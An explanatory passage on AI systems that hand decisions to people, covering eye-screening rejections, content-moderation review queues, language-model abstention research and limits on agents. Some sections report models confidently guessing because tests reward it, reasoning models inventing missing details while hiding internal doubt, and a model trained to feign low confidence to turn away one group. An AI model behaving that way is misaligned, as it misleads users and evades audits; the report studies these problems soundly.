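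The EyeArt study in the table gives a rough answer for adults. Under the old system of routine referral, 18.7% of patients saw an eye doctor within a year. With AI, 55.4% of those referred did so, and 29.4% of images were ungradable. If the same share of patients had ungradable images, and they saw an eye doctor as often as others who were referred, about 71 of every 100 patients were examined on the spot and another 16 later. Even without those 16, 71 is far more than the 19 under the old system. The study used earlier patients for comparison, and staff phoned people to arrange appointments, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

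### Which comparison settles the matter

There are two decisions to make about abstention in a clinic like this. One is whether the program should reject poor photographs or grade them anyway. If the aim is to get as many people with disease as possible to a specialist, rejecting is better when:

**attendance after a rejection > share of disease the program would catch in poor images × attendance after a positive result**

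If the program would catch half the disease in poor images and 50% of patients attend after a positive result, rejecting those images is better as long as more than 25% attend after a rejection. Both results require the same journey, so low attendance is a reason to grade poor images only if patients take a rejection much less seriously than a positive result. Rejection also sends many healthy people to specialists, which can delay treatment for everyone if it lengthens the queue.

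The other decision is whether to use the program at all, and the result depends on the service it would replace. In this made-up example, 100 people in each of three towns have disease that needs treatment. In each town, the program rejects the images of 30 of them and detects disease in 63 of the other 70. Specialists reading every photograph remotely would detect disease in 85 of the 100.

| | Slow remote reading | Well-run remote reading | No screening before |
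|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance after a specialist's result | 40% | 80% | – |
| Attendance after the AI's result | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Reach a specialist without AI | 34 | 68 | 0 |
| Reach a specialist with AI, not counting rejected patients | 32 | 50 | 32 |
| Share of rejected patients who must attend for the AI to do as well | 8% | 59% | 0% |

The first town is better off with the AI even if only one in seven rejected patients makes the journey, roughly the rate in Punjab. At that rate, 55 people in the second town would get a specialist's care instead of 68. An evaluation of accuracy on gradable images would give the same result in all three towns. If the second town sent rejected photographs to the specialists who used to read them, as the Thai clinics eventually did, rejected patients would be about as well off as before.

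*Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (2024) is the protocol for a trial that randomly assigns 2,364 people to an immediate AI result or to a phone call after human grading, typically two to four weeks later. The main outcome is the share of people with disease that truly needs referral who attend the eye clinic, which is close to the right measure. When a patient's images are ungradable, researchers can only know whether that patient needs referral if somebody examines them. A clinic without the money for a trial could still record how many patients with ungradable images have seen a specialist after three months, and phone the rest.

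## Content moderation that leaves ambiguous posts to people

Social media platforms also use software that leaves some decisions to people. A post stays up or stays hidden while it waits for review, and the people it affects may never learn that it was in a queue. In an eye clinic, by contrast, staff tell the patient when the software can't grade a photograph.

Facebook and TikTok remove most rule-breaking posts automatically and leave many ambiguous ones to human reviewers. Both companies cut moderation staff in 2026. Facebook's figures for the European Union suggest that automation leaves reviewers with posts that are harder to judge but spares them many of the most disturbing ones.

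### From upload to appeal

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires, describes how software compares each post with text, images and videos that Meta has already found to break its rules. The software normally removes exact or nearly identical copies. This is inexpensive and reliable, but if the original decision was wrong, the software repeats the mistake for every copy.

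Classifiers, which are models that estimate whether a post breaks a rule, can also assess material nobody has seen before. Depending on the result, the software may remove the post, leave it alone, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company may automatically remove a post that its systems rate as almost certain to break a rule, and it ranks less certain cases for its review teams. Users can appeal against a removal.

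The simplest version of this system has two thresholds, which follow from Chow's rule once the two kinds of error have different penalties. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rules, a the harm of wrongly removing a post, b the harm of wrongly leaving one up, and d the cost of a review. Removing the post has an expected loss of (1 − p) × a, and leaving it up has an expected loss of p × b. If reviewers are always right, a review is worthwhile when d is smaller than both, which means:

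**d/b < p < 1 − d/a**

Suppose wrongly removing a post does 1 unit of harm (a = 1) and having a person review it is a burden equal to 0.1 units (d = 0.1). If leaving up a crude insult does 0.5 units of harm (b = 0.5), people should review posts that have a 20% to 90% probability of breaking the rules. If leaving up a death threat does 4 units (b = 4), they should review posts from 2.5% to 90%. The software can therefore leave up a possible insult that has a 10% probability of breaking the rules, but it should send a possible death threat with the same probability to a person.

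### Ambiguity, severity and reach

A post is ambiguous if it is hard to tell whether it breaks a rule. For example, "I'll kill you" may be a threat or a joke between friends. Ambiguity is different from severity, which is how much harm a violation would do, and from reach, which is how many people see the post. A beheading video is severe but not ambiguous. A sarcastic remark about a neighbour may be very ambiguous even if only five people see it.

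Platforms usually send a post to a person because it is ambiguous. Meta says it uses human review when a post's sentiment is unclear, its language is complex or its imagery depends too much on context. Meta then ranks posts for reviewers by severity, how quickly people are sharing them and how likely they are to break a rule. If there are more posts than reviewers can read, this ranking determines which ones they see, so an ambiguous insult with few readers may go unreviewed until people have stopped looking at it.

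Ranking posts by how likely they are to break the rules also puts ambiguous posts behind likely violations. Other things being equal, a post with a 90% chance of breaking the rules comes before one with a 50% chance, although the software would be wrong five times as often about the second. This order makes sense if the aim is to remove as much harmful material per hour as possible, but it means reviewers don't simply receive the hardest cases.

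Some decisions go to people because the consequences are serious, even when the post is clear. When Meta (2026) announced plans for more AI moderation, it said people would keep a key role in reports to law enforcement and in appeals from users whose accounts it had disabled.

### Why the best decision depends on the queue

Reviewers can read only a tiny share of what people post. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. If each reviewer worked 160 hours a month and spent 30 seconds on each post, together they could have read about 0.5% of the posts.

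As in Waymo's blackout, waiting for a review does more harm when the queue is long. A harmful post that is still visible does more damage the longer it waits, and a harmless one that the software has hidden keeps its author silenced. If d rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in the example above, the range worth reviewing shrinks to 60–70% for insults and 7.5–70% for threats, so thresholds set for a quiet day send people too many posts on a busy one.

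Lykouris and Weng built a model in which each post belongs to a type, such as a text with certain words in it. The software sees only the type and makes its best guess about whether to keep the post up. It then sends the post for review if

**β × r × ℓ ≥ Q**

Here r is the expected harm per period from relying on the software's guess, ℓ is the number of periods for which people would view the post, and Q is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The left side is the harm that a review could prevent, scaled by a constant β, and the right side measures congestion. β equals 1/√(K × ℓmax), where K is the number of types and ℓmax is the longest viewing time. Reviewers take their next post from the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed.

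Suppose there are four types and people view every post for 10,000 periods, so that β is 0.005. In the first type, half the posts do 0.1 units of harm per period and the other half do 0.1 units of good. The software can't tell them apart, but a wrong guess matters little, and r is 0.05. In the second type, one post in ten does 4 units of harm and the others do 1 unit of good. The software keeps them all up because they do more good than harm on average, and r is 0.4.

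The rule sends posts of the first type for review only while two or fewer posts are waiting, but sends posts of the second type while 20 or fewer are waiting. A pair of thresholds based on average harm could instead send the first type to reviewers, because its average is exactly on the borderline, and leave the second type up without review.

The guarantee limits *average regret*, the extra harm per period compared with an idealised plan that has the same number of reviewers but no harm from waiting. Regret can grow in proportion to how long people view posts if the software decides everything, if people review everything, or if the thresholds are fixed. Under the new rule, it grows at most with the square root of that time, even if the numbers of posts and reviewers fluctuate. If people view posts for 100 times as long, the limit on regret rises about tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Lykouris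 and Weng also proved that, in the worst case, no fixed deterministic policy can improve on square-root growth.

A second version of the algorithm has to learn how harmful each type of post is from reviewers' decisions, so it learns nothing about posts they never see. In Lykouris and Weng's example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. The text queue is always longer, so reviewers never reach a video, and the software, which has no data on videos, leaves them all up. The solution is to let one post at a time skip ahead of the queue if the software has too little data on its type.

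The proofs assume that reviewers always discover how harmful a post is. If reviewers don't understand the post's dialect, a review prevents less harm than the rule assumes.

### What the transparency figures measure

Facebook's DSA report gives how many posts were removed in the EU from January to June 2025 and how many of those removals were automated. These figures exclude advertisements and Marketplace listings.

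| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Automated | Not automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99.4% | 62,102 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 93.6% | 185,021 |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 377,837 | 76.9% | 87,248 |
| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 147,042 | 68.1% | 46,963 |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49.1% | 470,305 |
| Violent and graphic content | 26,177 | 43.8% | 14,709 |
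| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 14.7% | 1,156,494 |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11.1% | 606,854 |
| All removals, including other reasons | 23,800,120 | 81.3% | 4,460,439 |

Spam accounts for much of the automation, and without it the automated share falls to 66%. Software removed nearly all the spam and nudity, but people apparently made most of the decisions to remove bullying and incitement, which depend more on who is speaking to whom. The table doesn't include posts that reviewers read and left up. People also handled about 654,000 notices, apart from duplicates, from users who thought a post was illegal. Meta removed or restricted content in about a fifth of those cases.

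TikTok automates even more. In the second half of 2025, its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU without human review, and TikTok said 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct" (Social Media Today). TikTok removed about 27.8 million pieces of content in the EU in the first half of that year (TikTok, 2025). Applying the later rates to that total gives about 26 million automated removals, roughly 600,000 of them wrong. If TikTok treats a decision as correct unless a user successfully appeals, the true number of errors would be higher, because many people never appeal.

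The 97.6% also doesn't cover harmful posts that the software left up. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under the DSA, reviewed platforms' decisions to leave up reported hate speech between April 2025 and March 2026. It overturned 70% of them, including 83% of TikTok's and 61% of Facebook's, according to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. It reviewed only decisions that someone had disputed, so the error rate for all posts is surely much lower. But the software could be right about almost everything it removes and still miss a lot of hate speech.

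Comparisons between platforms are unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, the first to use a common EU format, and found problems with the data from all eight. TikTok submitted no records of individual decisions on 36 days, and X's records typically arrived a month late. Earlier research had found that Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their summaries but did not class the same kinds of action as fully automated in the EU's database.

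### Meta's change of January 2025

Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. In January 2025 it announced that it would keep searching for illegal and severe violations but rely more on user reports for less severe ones. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes and raised the confidence threshold at which the remaining systems could remove a post. It also began requiring more than one layer of review for some removals.

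By the end of March, mistakes in the United States had halved, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta also removed less content in many policy areas, which would by itself lower the number of mistakes, so the remaining removals were not necessarily twice as accurate. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a spike in March, but said its effort to reduce mistakes had contributed to the rise in graphic content.

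For less severe violations, platforms now often fall back on user reports. That may work for an insult sent to its target, although the victim has to report it. It works badly in a private group whose members all enjoy the abuse.

Meta later reported in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. This much lower figure is not comparable to the earlier estimate, which was a share of removals. People produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content, and 0.1% of 200 billion would be 200 million wrongful removals.

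The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook was 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025, down from 0.19–0.20% but still more than double the level before the change. It is hard to say how much of the increase came from the change in policy, because labelling also affects the figures. Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, for example, to better training for the reviewers who label its samples. The company is starting to use AI to measure prevalence. If that AI misses the same posts as the AI that enforces the rules, the statistics will leave those posts out.

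### Fewer reviewers in 2026

In March 2026, Meta said it would rely less on outside moderation companies over the next few years. These companies include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). AI would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as scams and drug sales. People would make the most complex and consequential decisions. Meta promised to deploy the new systems only once they consistently outperformed its existing methods.

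heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta. The company planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources expected this to save billions of dollars a year, but Meta denied that cost was the reason and cited quality instead (The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*).

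In July 2026 TikTok also cut its trust and safety team, which includes moderators, for the second year running, with job losses in Asia and Europe, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). Dan Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026) reported that layoffs at TikTok and Meta affected hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain, and that some of the work was moving elsewhere. These cuts therefore combine automation with relocation, and some moderators' jobs may have gone to people in other countries.

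In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that layoffs had left "skeleton teams", some about half their former size. They said the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that wrongly penalised users found it harder to reach someone who could help. Meta replied that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations, and that users could appeal.

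Employees' statements can't show how common such errors are. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also cites a count by the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The group can count only the cases it learns of, so part of the rise may come from more people reporting takedowns to it.

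### Whether people get a worse mix

One objection to automated moderation is that it handles the easy posts and leaves moderators to spend their day on horrifying ones. Companies reply that it spares moderators the worst material. We can roughly test these claims with Facebook's EU figures if we assume that people decided every removal Meta does not count as automated.

Three categories in the table are especially likely to be disturbing to look at: child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-injury, and graphic violence. Facebook removed about 551,000 posts in these categories, and people decided about 149,000 of those removals. Automation therefore spared people from reviewing 73% of the removed posts, which supports the companies' argument.

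Excluding spam, these disturbing categories made up 3.4% of the removals that people decided, compared with 4.3% of all removals, so people handled a slightly less disturbing mix than the whole. With spam included, the figures were 3.3% and 2.3%, but that comparison is less useful because no company would pay people to read 11 million spam posts.

The change in difficulty is clearer. Bullying, hateful conduct and incitement accounted for half of the removals that people decided and less than 4% of the automated ones. Judging threats and abuse takes more thought than recognising nudity, and reading them all day can be distressing too.

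These figures predate most of the 2026 changes, which could make reviewers' work more or less disturbing. Having AI take over repetitive graphic reviews should make it less so. But Meta has also begun using language models to remove posts from the queue when they are almost certainly harmless. Suppose a reviewer reads 400 posts a day, of which 300 are harmless and 20 are horrifying. If software removes 200 of the harmless posts and the company replaces them with more posts from the same filtered queue, the reviewer will see 40 horrifying posts a day instead of 20. The company needs fewer reviewers for the same queue, so automation may expose fewer people to horrifying posts while increasing the number each of them sees.

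Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok for three years, said the material that still reached people despite the software included terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). TikTok says automated technology accounted for more than 97% of the 188 million videos it removed in the second quarter of 2026. The remaining 3% or so would still be more than five million videos.

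Such work can cause lasting harm. In December 2024, former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta and its contractor Sama in Kenya filed medical reports in which a psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. People who join a lawsuit are not a random sample, so we can't tell from these diagnoses what share of moderators become ill. Dupré notes that critics have called Sama a "sweatshop" because it mistreated its workers and paid them very little. A company can fix low pay and poor working conditions without changing how its software sorts posts.

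### Whether people can judge what is left

The 13% drop in mistakes that Meta claims is an average, so it doesn't show whether people or AI should decide ambiguous posts. Most of the cases may be clear-cut, so a system could do better overall and still be worse than a person at recognising satire in Tamil. To show which is better at ambiguous posts, Meta would need to publish error rates for people and AI on the same ones, separately for each language.

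Language matters because a reviewer who can't follow a post has no advantage over the software. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* says automation routes posts to reviewers with the right language and subject expertise, which helps only if Meta still employs enough of them. Meta's newer AI covers languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. For a language that had no reviewers, even mediocre software may be an improvement. However, Meta's own employees say the AI's errors are worse outside English.

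The DSA requires the largest platforms to report their moderation staff for each official EU language, but not for Bengali or Sinhala. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that cuts to safety teams are most dangerous in the Global South, where online abuse has turned into offline persecution after past moderation failures. This is a critic's argument, and it does not measure the 2026 cuts. Still, wrongly leaving up an incitement to violence does more harm where violence is likely, so b in the formula above should be higher there and people should review more posts.

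Reviewers may also lack context. Meta gives some of them pop-up explanations of certain words and a tool that highlights slurs. These help with vocabulary, but a stranger still can't tell whether two people who insult each other are friends. The post's author and the person who reported it may know, so an appeal that lets them explain is more useful than a second look at the same words.

Cutting human review also removes a source of training data. Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' past decisions, and slang, code words and scams keep changing. The text-and-video example in Lykouris and Weng's paper supports continuing to send reviewers some posts from every language and category, including those the software seems able to handle. Otherwise, a classifier could keep misclassifying posts with a new phrase with high confidence, and no reviewer would see the posts that could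 be used to correct it.

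## Language models that should say they do not know

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can be as confidently wrong as a moderation classifier given new slang, and on a much wider range of questions. A chatbot can give an invented drug dose as fluently as a correct one, and usually nobody checks the answer before the user reads it. If it answers "I don't know" instead, the user becomes the fallback and has to look elsewhere.

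Deciding question by question whether a model should answer requires a signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The best models of late 2026 do far better than those of 2025 on a test that penalizes wrong answers. However, the available signals tend to fail on unfamiliar questions, where users most need them.

### Signals of uncertainty

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, which software can compare with a threshold. The product can be misleadingly low. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give only 0.59, but the model may give the fact itself a high probability and split that probability among several ways to phrase it.

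Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested five models through a service that didn't reveal token probabilities, so they looked for signs of doubt in the wording of the answers. They asked 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one with a key detail missing. For example, the incomplete version of a question about Geronimo asked only which tribe "this chief" belonged to. The models declined or asked for clarification on 34% of the incomplete questions. Of their answers to the rest, 52% were wrong, compared with 39% for complete questions.

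Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The researchers scored hedging by its AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5, and hedging scored 0.56. By their figures, a user who ignored every hedged answer would lower the error rate only from about 44% to 40%. The models ran with little or no reasoning, and nobody asked them to rate their confidence in an answer. Asking for a percentage might have produced a better signal.

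Agreement between a model's answers to the same question is more useful. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. The published scores imply these results.

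| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's errors, but also a seventh of its right answers. A quarter of the answers that passed were still wrong, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

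A separate verifier is a second program that estimates whether an answer is right. It may be another language model, or a small *probe* that reads the first model's internal activity. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes methods that compare a probe's estimate or the token probabilities with a threshold while the model is still writing. Stopping early saves computation, but a model that keeps writing may correct a wrong intermediate answer or change a right one to a wrong one. Developers can score a verifier by its AUROC or risk-coverage curve, like any other signal.

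### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal methods choose the threshold for any of these signals, using questions whose answers are already known. Suppose a hospital has *n* such questions and will accept a probability of at most α that the model answers a new question wrongly. It fixes the model and the signal, runs them on all *n* questions, and picks the lowest threshold at which

**(number of wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α**

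With 999 questions and α = 5%, the threshold can let through at most 49 wrong answers. This guarantees that the model has at most a 5% chance of answering the next question wrongly. The guarantee holds however poor the signal is, because a poor signal makes the model decline more often.

The guarantee assumes that the new question is *exchangeable* with the calibration questions, meaning that any ordering of all 1,000 was equally likely. A random sample from the same stream of questions satisfies this. If the hospital calibrated the model on questions about adults and then opens a children's ward, the guarantee no longer applies, and the formula includes no check for this.

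Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits only the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, which is the silent-failure rate of Traub and colleagues. If the model answers only 20% of questions, a 5% limit allows a quarter of its answers to be wrong. The limit also applies to an average over all questions and possible calibration samples, so the error rate for one rare disease could be far higher.

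Another version returns a set of possible answers that includes the right one with probability at least 1 − α, under the same assumption. A large set indicates uncertainty. In one of the medical tests in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), the small model Llama 3.1 8B got 54% of the questions right and abstained on fewer than 1%. Its conformal sets contained about four options on average, so they revealed uncertainty that its abstentions did not.

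### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers train and select models with tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten influential tests the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

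Ranking models by accuracy can put the less reliable one first. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini ranks lower, with 16.0% right, but it got only 20.8% wrong because it declined to answer most of the questions.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose L points and "I don't know" earn 0. A model with a probability *p* of being right expects to score p − (1 − p) × L by answering. This is above zero only when

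**p > L / (1 + L)**

A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 points with no penalty, 0.2 with a penalty of 1, and −0.6 with a penalty of 3, so the model should decline only in the last case. This is Chow's rule with d set to 1/(1 + L).

Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state the penalty for errors in the question, so that models can adjust to it. When the instructions said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and scored 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Its accuracy had been lower before because it abstained more, not because it had less knowledge. The four models in the table abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency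 check, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

The argument about incentives is sound, since guessing is always the best policy under right-or-wrong scoring. It is less clear how much of the problem this explains, because the experiment changed the instructions and scoring for finished models and did not compare models trained under different scoring rules.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

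*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. The questions fall into six types: those nobody knows the answer to, those with a false premise, those whose answer may have changed since training, matters of opinion, those that lack necessary facts, and those whose meaning is unclear. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given.

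The main score was the share of these questions on which the model abstained, which included expressing doubt or pointing out the missing information. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on a set of known unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Among Llama models, increasing the size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

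Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were built from. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects the reasoning training had concentrated on. For some of these tests, the researchers deleted the background of a problem and left only the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing details and used them to solve the problem.

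Their written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but don't say so. Reasoning training typically rewards a correct final answer, which fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation. In one family of models with published intermediate versions, abstention fell after the training stage that rewarded checkable answers. A system prompt that listed when to abstain helped both kinds of model, so developers can fix part of the problem without retraining.

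### What changed in 2026

The newest model in that study is now well over a year old, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined six model families and again found that reasoning training widened the gap between how well models answer and how well they abstain. The models also wrote long chains of reasoning about questions they should have declined to answer. Rewarding more efficient reasoning during training improved abstention.

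Scores on tests that penalize wrong answers have risen sharply. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. In November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, lists top scores of 54, 48 and 46.

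The models reached these scores in different ways. The table shows approximate results, calculated from the models' published scores, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which came first, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came third.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly answered | 37% | 10% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
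| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, so it would be the better choice for a quiz. But when a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, it would be barely more useful than no answers at all. Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

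A model can also abstain often without abstaining on the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight current models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. The researchers then replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so that abstaining was the only good response. Abstention rose by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant for only two models. The developers seem to have chosen very different thresholds for abstaining, while the models' ability to tell when they should abstain remains weak. However, a model that doesn't know the right answer can't notice that it is missing, and it may already have been abstaining for good reason.

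### Unfamiliar questions and rare disasters

Training shapes a model's confidence only on the kinds of cases in the training data. For example, a simple classifier might separate two classes with a line and be more confident about cases farther from the line. If it is 88% confident at a distance of 1, the usual formula makes it more than 99.999% confident at a distance of 10, even if no training case was that far out. A bizarre input can therefore get a higher confidence score than an ordinary one.

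Language models are more complicated, but they also get questions that their training data barely covers. Kalai and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, a model that has completed only its first stage of training will get facts wrong at a rate at least about equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

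A consistency check would have caught that error. It is less likely to catch an error on a question that resembles a familiar one. A model asked whether a pound of feathers or two pounds of lead is heavier might say every time, with high token probabilities, that they weigh the same, because that is the answer to the usual riddle. A verifier that learned from similar text could make the same mistake. A conformal threshold offers no protection if the calibration questions included none of this kind.

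Testing language models on rare subjects is hard because few people know the right answers. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist, so a model that explains one as if it were real must be wrong. The paper found that models' behaviour on these invented concepts reliably predicts their behaviour on rare real ones, so developers can produce as many test questions as they need without finding an expert for each.

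A low average error rate can also hide rare errors that do great harm. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 test questions without a single dangerous mistake. The true rate of dangerous mistakes could still be as high as about 0.3%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, a service that answers a million such questions a day would give about 3,000 dangerous answers daily.

The signals also estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, not how much harm it would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym with a wrong weight limit for a lift. The penalty L should be much higher for the lift, but a single threshold treats the two alike. Models don't reliably correct for this. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that AI agents were no better at abstaining when a task would change something than when it only involved looking up information. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer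 would do better to set a fixed rule, such as never giving a child's dose without the child's weight, than to rely on a confidence score.

### Who is declined

Averages can hide differences between groups of people as well as between errors. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2021) found that letting models abstain raised average accuracy across five image and text datasets but could widen the gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy on the answered cases fell as the model abstained more.

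This happens when a model relies on a clue that works for most people but leads to wrong answers about a minority. It then has high confidence in its wrong answers about the minority and low confidence in its right ones. In this made-up example, raising the confidence threshold removes more right answers than wrong ones for the minority.

| | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
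| Right and wrong, answering everything | 850 and 50 | 40 and 60 | 890 and 110 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 40% | 89% |
| Right and wrong, after abstention | 810 and 10 | 10 and 40 | 820 and 50 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 20% | 94% |

An evaluation that reported only the last column would show an improvement, even though half the people in the small group get no answer and four-fifths of the rest get a wrong one.

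Jones and colleagues found that the problem largely disappeared when they used models trained to do well on the worst-off group. These models had similar accuracy across groups before declining any cases, and declining cases then improved accuracy for every group. In the same year, in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, Lee and colleagues proposed a training method that aims to make a given score mean the same thing for every group. Developers can also equalise error rates by setting a separate threshold for each group. But if the model is worse at judging one group, equalising error rates means declining more of that group's cases, and the people affected then depend on the fallback.

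For chatbots, the groups may differ in language or education. Sadi and colleagues cite research by Poole-Dayan and colleagues showing that language models do worse for users who seem less educated or less fluent in English. These users may also find it harder to check an answer or get one elsewhere. A developer who publishes error rates should therefore report errors and abstentions for each language.

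### False uncertainty

An institution could also use abstention to turn people away on purpose. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, showed how to train a model to report low confidence for a chosen group while remaining accurate. A bank that didn't want customers from a certain district could use such a model to score loan applications. The model would correctly predict that many applicants from the district would repay, but it would report confidence below the bank's threshold. The bank could then tell them the model's confidence was too low and leave their applications waiting. Standard tests would probably miss this, because overall accuracy would stay high.

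Rabanser's proposed check has two parts. An auditor first runs the model on cases with known outcomes and compares its confidence with its accuracy. If answers given with 60% confidence are right 95% of the time, the model's confidence scores are too low. The bank might show the auditor a model with accurate confidence scores and use another on its customers, so the second part is a cryptographic proof that a score came from the audited model. The proof doesn't reveal the model's inner workings, which the bank may want to keep secret.

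The audit works only if the auditor's cases include enough people from the targeted group. It also can't detect a bank that uses an honest model but never reviews the applications the model declines to decide. To catch that, a regulator would have to record how long these applicants wait and what decision they finally get.

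## AI agents restricted to routine tasks

An AI agent can refund a purchase, change a booking or send a prescription to a pharmacy by itself, whereas a chatbot that gives a wrong answer leaves the user to act on it. Developers therefore confine many agents to routine tasks and have them pass everything else to people.

Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals and the payments company Klarna's customer service both limit AI to routine requests and leave the rest to people. Much more is known about the requests the AI handles than about what happens to the others.

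### How developers set the limits

A hypothetical AI agent handles refunds for an online shop. Its developer gives it one task, refunding items bought in the last 90 days. Its tools let it read orders and issue refunds, but not change a customer's address or password. It can refund up to $50 per claim and $2,000 a day. It must stop and ask a person if a customer reports an injury or disputes a charge.

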